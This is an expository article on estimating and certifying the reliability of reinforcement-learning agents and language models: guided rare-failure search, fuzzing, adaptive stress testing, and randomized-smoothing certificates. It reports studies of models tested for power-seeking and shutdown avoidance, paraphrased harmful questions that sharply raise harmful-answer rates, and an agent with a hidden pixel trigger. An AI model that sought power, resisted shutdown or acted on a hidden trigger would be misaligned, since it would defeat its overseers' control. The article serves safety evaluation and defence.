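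Suppose 1% of starts are awkward, the agent fails from these 1% of the time, and it never fails from the others. The true failure rate is then 1 in 10,000. A tester who runs 10,000 random episodes will see one failure on average, but has a 37% chance of seeing none.

Now suppose the tester picks awkward starts 99% of the time. Each failure from one of them gets a weight of 0.01/0.99, or 1/99. The 9,900 runs from awkward starts produce about 99 failures, whose weights add up to 1. Dividing by 10,000 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. Because the estimate now uses about 99 failures instead of one, its typical error is about 10%.

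Uesato and colleagues show that the estimate is most accurate when q is proportional to p(x)·√f*(x), so a start that is four times as likely to fail should get twice its usual share of the runs. They used the predictor in place of f*. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% probability, took 750 guided episodes instead of 11,000 for the driving agent, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid.

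These savings of about 14-fold and 34-fold are much smaller than the 198-fold and 3,100-fold savings in the search for a first failure. That search can stop at any failure, but estimating the total requires sampling every kind of failure that contributes much to it.

Better estimates also help a developer decide which version of an agent to deploy. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, which left them tied. The version chosen with the guided method was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen with random testing. Reliability rose and fell during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor choice.

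### When related agents fail differently

The method assumes that the finished agent fails from roughly the same starts as its weaker versions, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not enough if the failures look nothing alike. Training can cause this, since an agent may learn to handle the starts that used to defeat it but keep other weaknesses. One of the five humanoid agents no longer failed from any of the starts that had caused failures during its training, so the search had to fall back on random testing, which brought the expected total to 220,000 episodes.

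If the predictor gives low scores to the starts from which the finished agent fails, a guided search may never try them. Even if it tries a few, its estimate of the failure rate can be badly wrong. In the example above, suppose the agent also fails once in 1,000 runs from ordinary starts, in a way that its weaker versions did not. The true failure rate is then about 0.11%. Only 100 of the tester's 10,000 runs begin from ordinary starts, so there is a 90% chance that none of those 100 fails. In that case the estimate is about 0.01%, 11 times too low. If one of them does fail, that failure is weighted by 0.99/0.01, so it counts as 99 failures and the estimate jumps to about 1%, nine times too high. The method is still unbiased, but almost every individual estimate is badly wrong.

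Uesato and colleagues offer two safeguards. The first is to train the predictor on weaker agents, which usually makes it overstate the risk and so less likely to neglect a dangerous starting condition. The second is to run random tests alongside the guided ones and use the random result if it includes several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing. Neither safeguard helps much if the agent has a new kind of failure that is too rare for random testing to find. The researchers confirmed that their humanoid estimates were accurate by also running 20 million random episodes, but a tester who could run that many would not need the guided method.

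### Random testing against five fuzzers

Fuzzing, a technique from software testing, runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find ones that make it crash. Most fuzzers for reinforcement learning agents repeatedly alter earlier starting conditions and keep the promising ones. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five such methods with random testing, a baseline that many earlier studies had left out. Each method had 12 hours per environment, and the researchers repeated every experiment five times.

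The simplest environment was MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The testers varied only one number, the car's starting position. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot crosses rough ground described by 15 numbers. In CARLA, a city-driving simulator, they varied 63 numbers, including the weather and the positions of other vehicles. A crash counted only if a second, more reliable agent succeeded from the same start, which excluded impossible tasks.

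A fuzzer called MDPFuzz found the most crashes in all three environments.

| Environment | Random: tests | Random: crashes | MDPFuzz: tests | MDPFuzz: crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 626,885 | 5,731 | 446,376 | 5,861 |
| BipedalWalker | 444,764 | 8,026 | 359,301 | 11,945 |
| CARLA | 2,377 | 157 | 1,909 | 291 |

The share of tests that crashed was 1.4 times as high for MDPFuzz as for random testing on MountainCar, 1.8 times on BipedalWalker and 2.3 times on CARLA. But choosing each test takes time, so MDPFuzz ran between 19% and 29% fewer tests. As a result, it found only slightly more crashes in total than random testing on MountainCar.

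Slower methods lost even more. On BipedalWalker, the fuzzer QDFuzz had the highest crash rate of any method (5.6% of its tests), but it ran so few tests that it found only 7,330 crashes, fewer than random testing. SeqDivFuzz, which checks during each run whether the agent's behaviour is new, completed 7,413 tests and found 97 crashes. On CARLA, a random test took about 18 seconds, so the time spent choosing tests mattered less. All six methods ran roughly 2,000 tests there, and MDPFuzz's better-chosen tests gave it a clearer lead.

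The number of variables matters too. When only the starting position varies, more than 600,000 random tests cover the possibilities so thoroughly that guided search can find little they miss. No realistic number of tests can cover 63 variables this thoroughly, so a search that builds on promising starts can help more. Kang and colleagues give a similar explanation, although the environments also differ in their agents and simulation speeds. The CARLA result is also uncertain, because the standard deviation of MDPFuzz's crash count over the five runs was 55% of its average.

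Random testing did well here partly because the failures were not rare. The three agents failed in 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of random tests. By contrast, 12 hours of random testing on Uesato and colleagues' median humanoid agent would have had about an 86% chance of finding no failures. The benchmark therefore shows which methods find common failures fastest, but not which would find a failure that happens once in 100,000 episodes.

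### What the fuzzers missed

A crash count is also a poor measure of how many different weaknesses a method has found, because Kang and colleagues counted two crashes as distinct if either the start or the agent's path differed. When they grouped the CARLA crashes by the agent's behaviour, those from MDPFuzz fell into two groups, those from random testing into about six, and those from a slower method that generates starts with a diffusion model into about ten.

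In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) argue that testers should look for different kinds of faults rather than as many failures as possible. They divide the agent's possible behaviours into types and, for each type, keep the starting state that led to the lowest reward. They use reward because a pass or fail result does not show how close a successful episode came to failure. Kang and colleagues call this approach QDFuzz.

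The six methods also rarely found crashes from the same starts. The overlap between searches gives an estimate of the total number of failing starts, much as biologists estimate the size of an animal population from how many animals turn up in two separate samples. If two independent searches each find 100 failing starts and have only one in common, there are probably about 100 × 100 / 1 = 10,000 in total, and the searches have missed nearly all of them.

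This estimate would be too high if the two methods tend to select different kinds of starts. Nearly identical starts may also expose the same weakness without counting as an overlap. Low overlap therefore suggests that many failures remain undiscovered, but it doesn't show how many.

The retraining experiments are better evidence that the methods find different weaknesses. After Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker agent on QDFuzz's crashes, QDFuzz found 42% fewer crashes than before, but MDPFuzz found 31% more. A developer who retested only with QDFuzz would have believed that the agent had become safer.

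Crashes from different methods have something in common just before they happen. A warning system trained on one method's crashes classified episodes from the other methods with at least 93% accuracy, using 25 steps from each episode. For crashes, these were the last 25 steps, when the robot may already have been falling.

### The most likely way to fail

Adaptive stress testing looks for the failure most likely to happen in normal use. The tester trains a second agent to choose disturbances throughout the episode, such as a pedestrian's movements. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the simulator outputs after each step how likely the disturbance was and whether a failure has occurred, and the second agent's reward depends on both. If the reward for each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, the rewards add up to the logarithm of the probability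 of the whole sequence. Among sequences that end in failure, the one with the highest total reward is then the most likely.

The reward also needs to guide the search before it has found any failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes the usual solution, subtracting a "miss distance" d from the reward if an episode ends safely. For two aircraft, d could be the distance by which they missed each other, so the search can approach a collision by finding closer and closer misses.

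*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes using this method on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision. The search found several kinds of near mid-air collision in simulation, and the results became part of the evidence for certifying the system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and showed that deep reinforcement learning was more efficient than an earlier search technique and found failures that were more likely to occur.

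The probability of the most likely failure can be far below the overall failure rate. Suppose one crash-causing sequence of disturbances occurs with probability 1 in a million, and 10,000 others each occur with probability 1 in 10 million. A search for the most likely failure would ideally return the first sequence, but the total probability of a crash is about 1 in 1,000, and fixing only that sequence would barely change it.

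Adaptive stress testing is also poorly suited to finding attacks, because it gives a low score to damaging sequences that would almost never occur by chance.

### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Developers of language models have a similar problem. A model may answer billions of queries a day and chooses its words partly at random, so a test with a few thousand queries can miss failures that will occur in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that each test query produces a given harmful behaviour, then uses the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest among many more queries.

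Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

−ln Q(n) = C · n⁻ᵏ

where C and k are constants that they fit to the data. Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries begin at a probability of 1 in a million and the riskiest 0.1% begin at 1 in 10,000. Then −ln Q has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. If it falls by another third each time n grows tenfold, the riskiest query in 10,000 would have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. A small test in which no query seems dangerous can therefore predict trouble in wider use.

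When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the maximum over 90,000 in their misuse tests, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also tested whether a model would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down, varying the instructions that set it up for a particular job, such as medical assistant. On questions where no instructions in the small test made the model favour the bad option, forecasts of that option's highest probability were off by 0.14 on average. These were multiple-choice questions, and a model may behave differently when it can act freely.

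The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues note that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model, a case the experiments do not cover.

Other researchers keep the query fixed and estimate how often the model's random choices lead to a failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) create an unsafe version of the model by changing its internal activations, sample answers from it, and weight them to match the original. Uesato and colleagues also used importance sampling, but with a predictor learned from earlier versions of the agent instead of an unsafe model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues' estimates were similar to those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Their method requires access to the model's weights, and their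 experiments covered only single questions and answers.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), Yang, Mittal and colleagues retrain a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often. In the setting where results were easiest to check, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, even after they accounted for training the copy. Those events were particular words or word fragments appearing, which is much simpler than an agent deleting a database. The models were also small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters.

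The weights have the same problem here as in the example with awkward starts. If the altered model rarely produces a kind of failure that the original does produce, most estimates will be too low and a few will be far too high. Longer outputs make this worse, for the same reason that long episodes made the Advis weights unusable.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, try to avoid the problem by extrapolating. They start with a model given extra training to make a failure rarer, then reverse the effect of that training and keep going in the same direction until failures are common. They use these failures to calculate the failure rate and how quickly its logarithm changes, then extrapolate the logarithm in a straight line back to the starting model. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct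 measurement. Extrapolation avoided some large errors that weighting produced on longer pieces of code, where failures took several forms. But the method assumes the line stays straight, which a tester can't check where failures are too rare to measure.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and periodically pause sampling to shift their budget to the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in failure. They judge this likelihood from the model's internal activations.

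All these estimates are for a fixed query and can change drastically if someone rewords it. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each harmful question, without trying to break the safeguards. For one question, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion, and for the worst paraphrase it was 1.5 in 1,000. Plain sampling could never confirm the first figure, but many other questions also showed differences of several orders of magnitude. A person who wants a harmful answer can try 25 wordings in a few minutes.

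### A low failure rate and a chosen start

The same problem arises for the humanoid agent. Its failure rate of 1 in 110,000 is an average over about 60 million starting poses. If the agent always fell from 545 of those poses and never from the others, its failure rate would be the same. An adversary who could choose the pose could then make the agent fall every time by choosing any one of the 545.

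Guided search makes the tester more likely to find such a pose first. Like any successful attack, that pose puts only an upper limit on the agent's worst-case performance. Importance sampling gives a better estimate of the failure rate, but even a perfect estimate would leave the worst pose unknown, unless the rate were exactly zero.

The adversary in this example is also weak, because it can only choose from the tester's list. Uesato and colleagues deliberately kept their search within the distribution the agent had trained on. An attacker who alters the agent's observations during the episode can create inputs outside that distribution, and neither the search nor the estimate covers them.

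## How does adding noise to the agent turn random tests into a guarantee?

Random tests can still support a certificate if the agent adds random noise to everything it observes whenever it plays, not only during the test. Researchers call this randomized smoothing.

### One noisy decision

Suppose the Pong agent adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of a frame and then picks the right move with probability p. An adversary now changes the frame by a perturbation of l2 length B before the agent adds its noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the probability of the right answer is still at least

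Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is again the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. If p is 99% and B equals σ, the adversary can lower the probability to 91% at most. Cohen and colleagues were writing about image classifiers, but their proof assumes nothing about the model, so it covers a single decision by any policy.

The proof relies on the overlap between the noisy frames that the policy could receive with and without an attack. Without an attack, the noisy frame is drawn from a distribution centred on the true frame. An attack shifts the centre by a distance B but leaves the shape unchanged. If B is no larger than σ, the two distributions overlap heavily, so many of the frames that the policy receives under attack could easily have come up without one. The policy must treat such a frame the same way in both cases. The number of pixels doesn't affect the overlap,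 because the distributions differ only along the line between their centres.

Overlap alone gives a crude bound. At B = σ, the attack can make no event more than 38 percentage points less likely, so 99% could fall to 61%. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, gives the better figure of 91%. It identifies the policy that the attack would harm most among all those that are right with probability p. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) explains that the least robust model gives the right answer on inputs that are likely without the attack and unlikely with it.

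A small example shows why. Suppose there are only four kinds of noisy frame:

| Kind of frame | Probability without attack | Probability under attack |
|---|---|---|
| W | 40% | 10% |
| X | 30% | 20% |
| Y | 20% | 30% |
| Z | 10% | 40% |

A policy that is right only on W and X is right 70% of the time without the attack and 30% of the time under it. A policy that is right only on W, Y and Z also scores 70% without the attack, but scores 80% under it. No policy that scores 70% without the attack can score below 30% under it, because the attack shrinks the probabilities of W and X by the largest factors.

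With Gaussian noise, the attack changes a frame's probability by a factor that depends only on how far the noise has moved the frame in the direction of the attack. The worst policy is therefore right when that distance is below σΦ⁻¹(p) and wrong when it is above. Its decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the attack, like that of the linear policy discussed earlier. The attack moves the centre of the cloud of noisy frames a distance B towards this boundary, which gives the formula. The linear formula was only a rule of thumb for an ordinary network, but it is a proven worst case for a network that acts on noisy inputs, whatever the shape of the network's real boundary.

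Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier runs many noisy copies of an image through the network and returns the most common answer. If there are only two possible answers, the most common one cannot change as long as B is below σΦ⁻¹(p). A smoothed policy instead adds noise to each frame once and acts on the result. This requires almost no extra computation, but the agent's moves stay partly random, so the certificate has to be about probabilities and averages.

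### Why an adaptive adversary breaks the proof

If the adversary had to fix all its perturbations before the round, the proof would extend easily to the whole round. The noise in 100 frames of Pong could be treated as one list of 705,600 numbers, and the attack would shift the centre of that list's distribution by B.

An adaptive adversary can see what the agent does before choosing its next perturbation. Suppose an episode has two observations, each a single number, and the agent adds noise with σ = 1 to both. The agent moves up if the first noisy number is above its true value and down if it is below. The adversary leaves the first observation unchanged and learns the sign of the noise added to it from the agent's move. It then adds 1 to the second observation if the agent moved up and subtracts 1 if the agent moved down.

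If we plot the two noisy numbers against each other, half of the cloud of points has moved up and the other half down. The cloud is no longer round, so a proof that compares two identical round clouds doesn't apply. An adversary can also adapt the size of its perturbations, for example by saving its budget when the agent's own noise has already caused a mistake. The Neyman-Pearson lemma still describes the worst case, but the set of episodes it identifies can be too complicated for anyone to calculate its probability.

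Kumar and colleagues solved this by proving that no adaptive adversary can do more harm than a much simpler one does in the worst case.

The first step is to remove any randomness from the adversary. If the adversary chooses between two perturbations by tossing a coin, the agent's chance of winning is the average of its chances under each, so an adversary that always picks the more harmful one does at least as much damage.

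The adversary must also use its whole budget. If some is left over, it can enlarge its last perturbation, which pushes the cloud further towards failure and can only lower the worst-case probability.

They then work backwards from the last frame. Suppose the adversary has a budget of 5 for two frames and uses 3 on the first. The squared lengths of the changes can sum to at most 25, so it has √(25 − 9) = 4 left for the second. The adversary can choose the direction of the second change after seeing the agent's move, but the noise is spread equally in all directions, so the worst-case probability depends only on the length of the change. We can therefore replace the second change with a fixed change of length 4 to a single pixel. Both changes are then fixed before the agent adds noise to the first frame, and together they have the same effect on the worst case as one change of length 5 to a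 single pixel of that frame.

Repeating this step moves the whole budget to one pixel of the first frame of the episode. The agent has not yet revealed anything about its noise, so the adversary has nothing to adapt to. The comparison is again between two round clouds a distance B apart, so the formula for a single decision applies.

There is also a more direct way to see why adapting doesn't help. Write ηₜ for the total change to frame t, including the noise, and δₜ for the adversary's part. The Neyman-Pearson lemma ranks episodes by how much more likely the attack makes them:

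log (probability under attack / probability without attack) = Σₜ (2 ηₜ·δₜ − ‖δₜ‖²) / 2σ²

If the adversary always uses its full budget, this quantity is normally distributed in unattacked episodes, with mean −B²/(2σ²) and variance B²/σ², regardless of when and where the adversary acts or how it divides the budget. This distribution alone determines the worst case.

### The guarantee for a whole episode

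The theorem covers any yes-or-no outcome of an episode, such as winning or scoring at least 10 points. If the outcome has probability at least p when the smoothed agent plays without an adversary, then for every adversary with a per-episode budget B

P(outcome under attack) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

The adversary may know the agent's network, the true state of the game, and the exact noise in all earlier frames, but it must choose each perturbation before the agent draws the noise for that frame. The guarantee therefore holds for a deployed agent only if an attacker cannot predict the agent's random numbers and cannot alter a frame after the agent has added the noise, for example with malware.

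The theorem requires no assumptions about the game or the policy. It even holds when the next state depends on the whole history of play, which a Markov decision process rules out.

Nobody can improve the bound without such assumptions. Kumar and colleagues prove this with a one-step game. The agent takes the good action if a single number in its noisy observation is below a threshold, and the bad action otherwise. They set the threshold so that the agent takes the good action with probability p. An adversary who adds B to that number lowers the probability to exactly Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ). A tester who knows only p can't rule out that the real agent and game behave like this, so the certificate has to allow for it.

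### From 9,800 wins to a certificate

To use the theorem, a tester runs an ordinary random test, recording the smoothed agent's returns over m episodes without an adversary. The certificate is valid however the agent was trained, but developers usually train the agent with the same kind of noise, because a network trained only on clean frames tends to play badly on noisy ones, which would make p low.

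Many agents choose each move based on the last few frames. Kumar and colleagues add noise to each frame once, when it arrives, and keep the noisy version in the agent's memory. Their adversary can also alter each frame only once, before the agent stores it.

The next step is to allow for luck in the sampled episodes. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality does this for the whole distribution of returns at once. With confidence 1 − α, the observed share of episodes with a return of at most x is within

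√(ln(2/α) / 2m)

of the true probability, for every x simultaneously. For 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.0136. If the Pong agent wins 9,800 of its 10,000 noisy rounds, its true win rate under noise is therefore at least 96.6%. The theorem then gives

B = σ: Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.966) − 1) = Φ(0.83) ≈ 0.80

B = 2σ: Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.966) − 2) = Φ(−0.17) ≈ 0.43

So an adversary with a budget of σ can't push the agent's win rate below about 80%, and one with a budget of 2σ can't push it below about 43%. If σ is 0.1, a budget of σ is enough to change one pixel in one frame by a tenth of the range from black to white.

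When the only results are wins and losses, the Clopper-Pearson bound from ordinary random testing is tighter than DKW. The table compares the two bounds and includes an agent that won every test. All figures are guaranteed win rates at 95% confidence.

| Adversary's budget | 9,800 wins, DKW | 9,800 wins, Clopper-Pearson | 10,000 wins, Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 98% | 99.97% |
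| 0.5σ | 91% | 93% | 99.8% |
| σ | 80% | 84% | 99% |
| 2σ | 43% | 50% | 92% |
| 3σ | 12% | 16% | 67% |

Even rare failures under noise can greatly weaken the guarantee. Raising the observed win rate from 98% to 100% barely changes the first row, but it almost doubles the guarantee at 2σ. Once the agent wins every test, more testing improves the guarantee only slowly, as in the linear case. Going from 10,000 tests without a loss to 100,000 raises the largest budget with a guaranteed win rate above 50% from about 3.4σ to 4.0σ.

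A larger σ alone does not solve this problem. The certified budget grows in proportion to σ, but heavier noise makes the ball harder to see and lowers p. With DKW, an agent that won only 90% of its noisy rounds would have a guaranteed win rate of at least 58% at B = σ.

For games with more than two possible scores, the tester applies the theorem to each score separately. Let r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ r_m be the recorded returns, all zero or more, and let pᵢ be the lower bound on the probability of a return of at least rᵢ. Set r₀ = 0. In the form given by Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, the guarantee is

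expected return under attack ≥ Σᵢ (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) − B/σ)

Each term is the extra return from reaching the next score, multiplied by the guaranteed probability of reaching it. Suppose an agent scores 2 in half of its 10,000 noisy episodes and 3 in the other half. The DKW inequality gives a probability of at least 98.6% for a score of 2 or more and 48.6% for a score of 3. At B = σ, the theorem lowers these bounds to 88.7% and 15.1%. The guaranteed average is 2 × 0.887 + 1 × 0.151, or about 1.92, compared with 2.5 without an attack.

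Using the whole distribution of returns gives a stronger guarantee than using only the average. Wang, Moore and colleagues also give a simpler bound that needs only the average return and the range of possible returns. If returns can run from 0 to 3, that bound guarantees only 1.46 in this example, even if the tester knows the true average exactly. The guarantee is this low because an average of 2.5 could come from a mixture of 3s and 0s, which an adversary could exploit more easily.

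### Certified agents in four games

Kumar and colleagues certified agents in four standard tasks, with 10,000 noisy episodes and 95% confidence for each certificate.

| Task | New observation at each step | Length of an episode | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 numbers | Up to 200 steps | 1 for each step the pole stays balanced |
| Pong | 84 by 84 pixels | One round | 1 for a win |
| Freeway | 84 by 84 pixels | 250 steps | Game score |
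| Mountain Car | 2 numbers | Up to 999 steps | 1 if the car reaches its destination |

A noisy round of Pong took less than half a second on one graphics processor, so running 10,000 rounds for certification would take little more than an hour. The method can also give a guarantee on the return where a proof that no action changes would fail. In Mountain Car, for example, the action is a continuous acceleration, which almost any change to the input will alter slightly.

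In Cartpole, the agent earns a point for each step the pole is still up, so Kumar and colleagues bounded the probability of survival separately for each of the 200 steps and added the bounds. To keep the overall confidence at 95%, they gave each step's bound a confidence of 99.975%. This produced slightly better certificates than DKW.

Kumar and colleagues then attacked agents trained and tested without noise. Their attack targets the move that is most harmful by the agent's own estimates, and makes the smallest change it can find that triggers this move. It acts only when the estimated harm exceeds a threshold, which saves budget for later frames. The researchers tried several thresholds and reported the most damaging result for each budget.

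In Pong and Cartpole, the undefended agents scored lower under this attack than the smoothed agents are certified to score under any attack with the same budget. An attack score is an upper bound on an agent's worst-case score and a certificate is a lower bound, so this proves, apart from sampling error, that the smoothed agents have the better worst case at those budgets. Comparing attack scores alone could not prove this. Kumar and colleagues do not claim the same result for Freeway or Mountain Car, and their certificate for a full game of Pong, played to 21 points, was too weak to be useful.

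The attack especially affected the undefended Cartpole agent when the agent used five frames of memory. A version that used only the latest four numbers was much less vulnerable. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the additional inputs make the network more complex and easier to attack, which fits the geometric argument that more inputs give an adversary more ways to change the network's input.

The smoothed agents' scores under attack were far above the scores their certificates guaranteed, perhaps partly because such agents are hard to attack. Kumar and colleagues planned each perturbation by averaging the network's estimates over 128 random draws of noise. The agent acts on a single draw, so a perturbation that makes the wrong move look best on average can still fail on that draw. Wang, Moore and colleagues found a similar gap and add that their attacks used the perturbation budget from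 the first step onwards instead of saving it for the most important steps.

The certificate is probably also loose for Pong. It has to hold even for a game in which one number in the first frame decides the outcome, whereas a Pong player who makes a poor move early in a round usually has time to recover.

Wang, Moore and colleagues also tried to raise the certificates with a training method called CAMP, which trains the agent to keep a wide gap between the estimated values of its best and second-best actions under noise. They certified agents on five tasks with the same theorem and 10,000 noisy rounds each. In the five-frame version of Cartpole, with σ = 0.4, CAMP doubled the guaranteed return for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0, compared with agents trained on noisy observations without CAMP. The gains in Atari games were smaller. CAMP increased the training time for Pong on a graphics processor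 from about 13 hours to 28.

### The certificate covers only the agent that keeps its noise

The 9,800 wins prove a win rate of about 80% against any adversary with a budget of σ, provided the agent adds the same noise in every real game. If the developer uses the noise only in testing, the wins give no comparable guarantee for the deployed agent.

The proof requires noise because it depends on the overlap between the frames that the policy receives with and without an attack. Without noise, the policy receives either the true frame or the altered one, so there is no overlap. It can respond to these two frames in completely different ways, even if its responses to noisy frames were almost perfect.

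Suppose the earlier agent with a hidden trigger, which loses only when 100 particular pixels all become brighter in the same frame, now adds noise with σ = 0.1. An adversary who brightens each of those pixels by 1/255 raises the chance that a given one ends up brighter from 50% to only 51.6%. This makes it about 22 times as likely that all 100 end up brighter at once, but the probability is still only about 2 in 10²⁹ per frame, which is too unlikely to happen in practice.

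The trigger is still in the network, but the noise stops the adversary from setting it off with such a small change. A large enough change would still work. An adversary who could brighten all 100 pixels by 0.3 would have a budget of 3, or 30σ, and would win at least 87% of rounds.

Removing the noise can also make an agent safer, as with the earlier example of an agent that fails only on frames very far from the true one. An agent's results with noise can therefore be better or worse than its worst case without noise, and a record of wins and losses isn't enough to tell which.

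Cohen and colleagues distinguish randomized smoothing from some earlier work, which used a network's robustness to noise as a proxy for its robustness to attacks. Randomized smoothing uses the original network to build a new model, and the guarantee applies to the new model. Guarantees in later extensions also apply to the model with added noise. For example, *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) bounds a risk-sensitive measure of return for a policy with added Gaussian noise.

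The distinction is easy to miss when a developer uses smoothing only during training. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) trained teams of four simulated robots to reach their goals on a small grid without blocking each other. With ordinary training, the success rate was 95.8%, but it fell to 2.5% under the strongest attack. Ahmed then trained the robots' shared policy against attacks and added a term that rewards a larger certified radius under noise. After this training, the success rate was 95.0% without an attack and 77.5% under the strongest of 21 attack settings.

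These robots act without added noise, so the 77.5% is only an upper bound on their worst-case success rate. Ahmed also calculated certified radii for a noisy version of the policy, but explicitly treats them as a check on how smooth the network has become, not as a guarantee for the robots. Those radii would cover only individual actions anyway. To certify the team's success rate, Ahmed would have to keep the noise on during whole episodes and accept any resulting loss in ordinary performance.

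## How much do smoothing guarantees cover in practice?

Smoothing guarantees hold for any network and any game, but the adversary's budget they cover scales with σ, the standard deviation of the noise that the agent adds to its observations. With σ = 0.1, an agent that plays well under noise gets useful guarantees for total budgets of up to about 0.3. Since 2021, several groups have tried to extend these guarantees to other kinds of attack or larger budgets.

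### Guarantees for single actions

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, asked how much an adversary must change an observation to change the agent's action. Their method is for agents that estimate the value of every action and choose the highest. Before choosing, the agent averages each estimate over many noisy copies of the observation. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be the highest and second-highest averages, and suppose every estimate lies between V_min and V_max. Then no perturbation with an l2 length below

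r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹((Q₁ − V_min)/(V_max − V_min)) − Φ⁻¹((Q₂ − V_min)/(V_max − V_min))]

can change the action. The formula rescales the values to lie between 0 and 1, so that they can take the place of the probabilities in the formula for image classifiers. A value network has no fixed range, so Wu and colleagues estimated one from a large sample of states and clipped the network's outputs to it. They also used Hoeffding's inequality to allow for sampling error in the two averages.

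The radius is often tiny, because a single move rarely changes the expected return by much. Suppose the Pong agent's estimates run from 0 to 1, and its two best moves average 0.60 and 0.55. With σ = 0.1, the formula gives a radius of 0.0064. Brightening every pixel of the frame by one grey level changes the input by a distance of 0.33, about 50 times the radius.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to agents trained in nine different ways, across four environments. In Freeway, the agent trained with RADIAL was the most robust by this measure. In Pong, robust and vulnerable frames alternated regularly, perhaps because the ball travels back and forth. Wu and colleagues suggest that training could concentrate on the vulnerable frames.

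At some steps, smoothing cannot certify the agent's action because the top two action values are tied. Wang and colleagues, who developed the CAMP training method, measured the smallest gap between these values over 10,000 rounds of Cartpole. It was zero for agents trained only with noise and at most 0.0002 for CAMP agents, which are trained to widen the gap. These small gaps may not affect the score. When the pole is upright and still, pushing left and pushing right are about equally good, so an adversary can easily change the action but gains little by it. This vulnerability weakens a guarantee on the agent's actions but not one on its return.

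### From actions to returns

CROP also includes guarantees on the return. The simplest treats the noise in a whole episode as one long list. An adversary who changes each of T observations by a length of at most ε makes a total change of at most ε√T, and the average return then falls by at most

(J_max − J_min) · √(2/π) · ε√T / σ

where J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest possible returns. This bound is very loose. If the total change equals σ, it subtracts 80 percentage points from the Pong agent's win rate, which would leave 17% of a noisy win rate of 96.6%. The theorem for whole episodes guarantees 80% in the same case.

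Wu and colleagues therefore also bound percentiles of the return, which gives tighter results. For example, if the total change equals σ, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the returns without an attack.

Their third method searches through the game. At each state, it uses the action radius to list every action the adversary could cause within its per-step budget, then follows each one to the next state and repeats. The lowest return on any path is a guaranteed minimum for each episode, rather than for the average. Wu and colleagues report that these guarantees were often close to the returns they measured under attack. The search is practical only if the adversary can seldom change the action. If it could force either of two moves in each of 100 frames, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ paths to check. The search also requires a game that responds predictably to each action.

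### Other kinds of budget

Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, object that CROP does not cover an adaptive adversary. They also wanted guarantees for more than l2 changes to observations. Their method measures how far an attack can shift the distribution of episodes. Let p(τ) be the probability of an episode τ without an attack and q(τ) its probability under attack. An f-divergence is

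D(q‖p) = **E** over τ drawn from p of f(q(τ)/p(τ))

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The divergence is zero if the attack changes nothing, and it grows as the attack makes some episodes much more or less likely.

The tester first works out the largest divergence, κ, that the adversary's budget allows. The guarantee is then the lowest average return under any distribution within κ of p. There are infinitely many such distributions, but a standard result from convex optimisation reduces the problem to choosing two numbers, ν > 0 and η, that maximise

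ν · [η − **E** over τ drawn from p of f\*(η + κ − J(τ)/ν)]

Here J(τ) is the return and f\* is the convex conjugate of f. Every choice of ν and η gives a valid lower bound, so a poor choice only weakens the guarantee. Mu and colleagues choose ν and η using a small set of noisy episodes, then calculate the guarantee from a larger, fresh set.

They report higher guaranteed returns than earlier methods for l2 budgets, and faster computation. The higher returns must come from better use of a limited number of samples or score thresholds, because the bound itself cannot be improved. Kumar and colleagues' one-step game shows this for a yes-or-no outcome, and a version in which the return falls steadily as the noisy number rises extends it to the average return.

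The more distinctive guarantee in ReCePS covers an adversary who overrides some of the agent's actions. The l0 norm measures the adversary's budget by counting how many entries change. Mu and colleagues describe this guarantee as the first of its kind.

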